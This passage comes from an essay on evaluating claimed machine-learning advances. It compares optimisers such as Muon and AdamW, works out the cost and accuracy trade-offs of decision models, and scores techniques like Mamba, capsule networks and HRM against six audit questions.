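A technique may fix a weakness that the next generation of models doesn't have, or it may break when the model grows. HybridNorm, the other change that passed Zhao and colleagues' strict threshold, broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The rankings also changed, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth and a combination that had been seventh coming first.

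All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is a better result than the paper's title suggests, but Zhao and colleagues ran the larger baseline only once, and an unusually low score on that run would make all seven changes look good.

Muon, a newer optimiser, has a stronger record here. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW was the standard choice for nearly a decade. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used both to fine-tune six Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Muon had the higher average in five of the six.

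A new technique can also fail on small backbones and work on large ones, as chain-of-thought prompting did.

### The full cost

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 optimisers on eight problems with four tuning budgets, in more than 50,000 training runs. No optimiser was clearly best, and newer ones did not consistently beat Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as using the same computation to tune one.

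*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows that the better optimizer can depend on whether the comparison holds data or training time equal. When Muon and AdamW trained small models on equal amounts of data, Muon won all 20 comparisons. With equal training time, Muon led on image models but AdamW led on language models, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the time. AdamW also lost less performance without tuning. These results don't cover large training runs, where a faster version of Muon could change the ranking.

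A decision model's low price is a real gain only if it saves more than the model's extra mistakes cost. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a 2026 study, compared the cost and accuracy of several models on the same 65,228 decisions. OpenAI's Decisions API cost $18.69 and was right 70.6% of the time, while a reasoning model cost $642 and was right 88.4% of the time. If those rates hold for all the decisions, the extra $623 bought about 11,600 more correct ones, or about 5 cents each. The reasoning model is therefore cheaper overall whenever a mistake costs more than about 5 cents to fix, even though its bill is 34 times as high.

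### The questions applied

The table gives a short answer for each question, using the evidence available in December 2026:

| Technique | Matched baseline | Without the named part | Independent reproduction | Outside test | Better backbones | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Large gain on the same backbone | Longer answers explain part | Within months | Strong on public exams | Gain has lasted so far | Higher per answer |
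| Decision models | No accuracy gain | Nothing lost | Copies within a week | Behind the strongest models | Too early to tell | Low, but cheap rivals exist |
| Batch normalisation | Faster training | Gain real, explanation doubtful | Very widespread | Strong on ImageNet | Lasted in image models | Fewer training steps |
| Capsule networks | Lead reversed | Better without routing | Small datasets only | Weak on photographs | Never scaled | Slow on standard chips |
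| Transformer | Lead shrank | Training methods explain part | Many fields | Strong on translation | Grew with scale | Cheaper training |
| Mamba | Level on many tasks | Better with some attention | Confirmed by Nvidia | Weak at exact copying | Lasted in hybrids | Cheaper on long texts |
| KAN | Ahead on formulas only | Splines work elsewhere too | Mixed | Behind on images and text | Rare in language models | Often slower training |
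| HRM | Nearly level | Hierarchy adds little | Partly confirmed | 2% on harder puzzles | Smaller successor did better | Trains on each puzzle |

The questions aren't equally informative, so adding up the good answers in each row would be a mistake. The question about matched baselines counted against both the Transformer and capsule networks. Reproduction in other fields and growth with scale distinguish the two much more clearly, but took years to observe. Researchers can answer the first two questions within weeks if the code is public.

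Which column matters also depends on what the developer claimed. TypeSafe advertised Jev mainly as faster and cheaper than frontier models, so the lack of an accuracy gain doesn't refute its main claim.

### Useful products that fail and good ideas that fail early

None of the six questions measures convenience. If a free model takes an engineer a week to set up and a paid one takes an afternoon, the paid one may be the better purchase even if both are equally accurate. The buyer can count the engineer's time as a cost, but that cost varies by company, and no benchmark includes it. A cheap, simple product can also lead people to do work they would otherwise have skipped, as Jev did with paddo's queue of product matches.

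Tests can also underrate a good idea. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned 12 optimisers separately and found that D-Muon, a revised version of Muon, was a major improvement on the original, so an audit that included only the original would have underrated the idea.

An audit also can't cover methods that don't exist yet. In 2020 Schmidt and colleagues wrote that "there are now enough optimizers" and urged researchers to look for more substantial improvements. Muon appeared four years later, and the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it for pre-training, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Melis and colleagues were right in July 2017 that the LSTM could beat newer recurrent models. Their comparison didn't include the Transformer, which had come out a month earlier and later largely replaced them.
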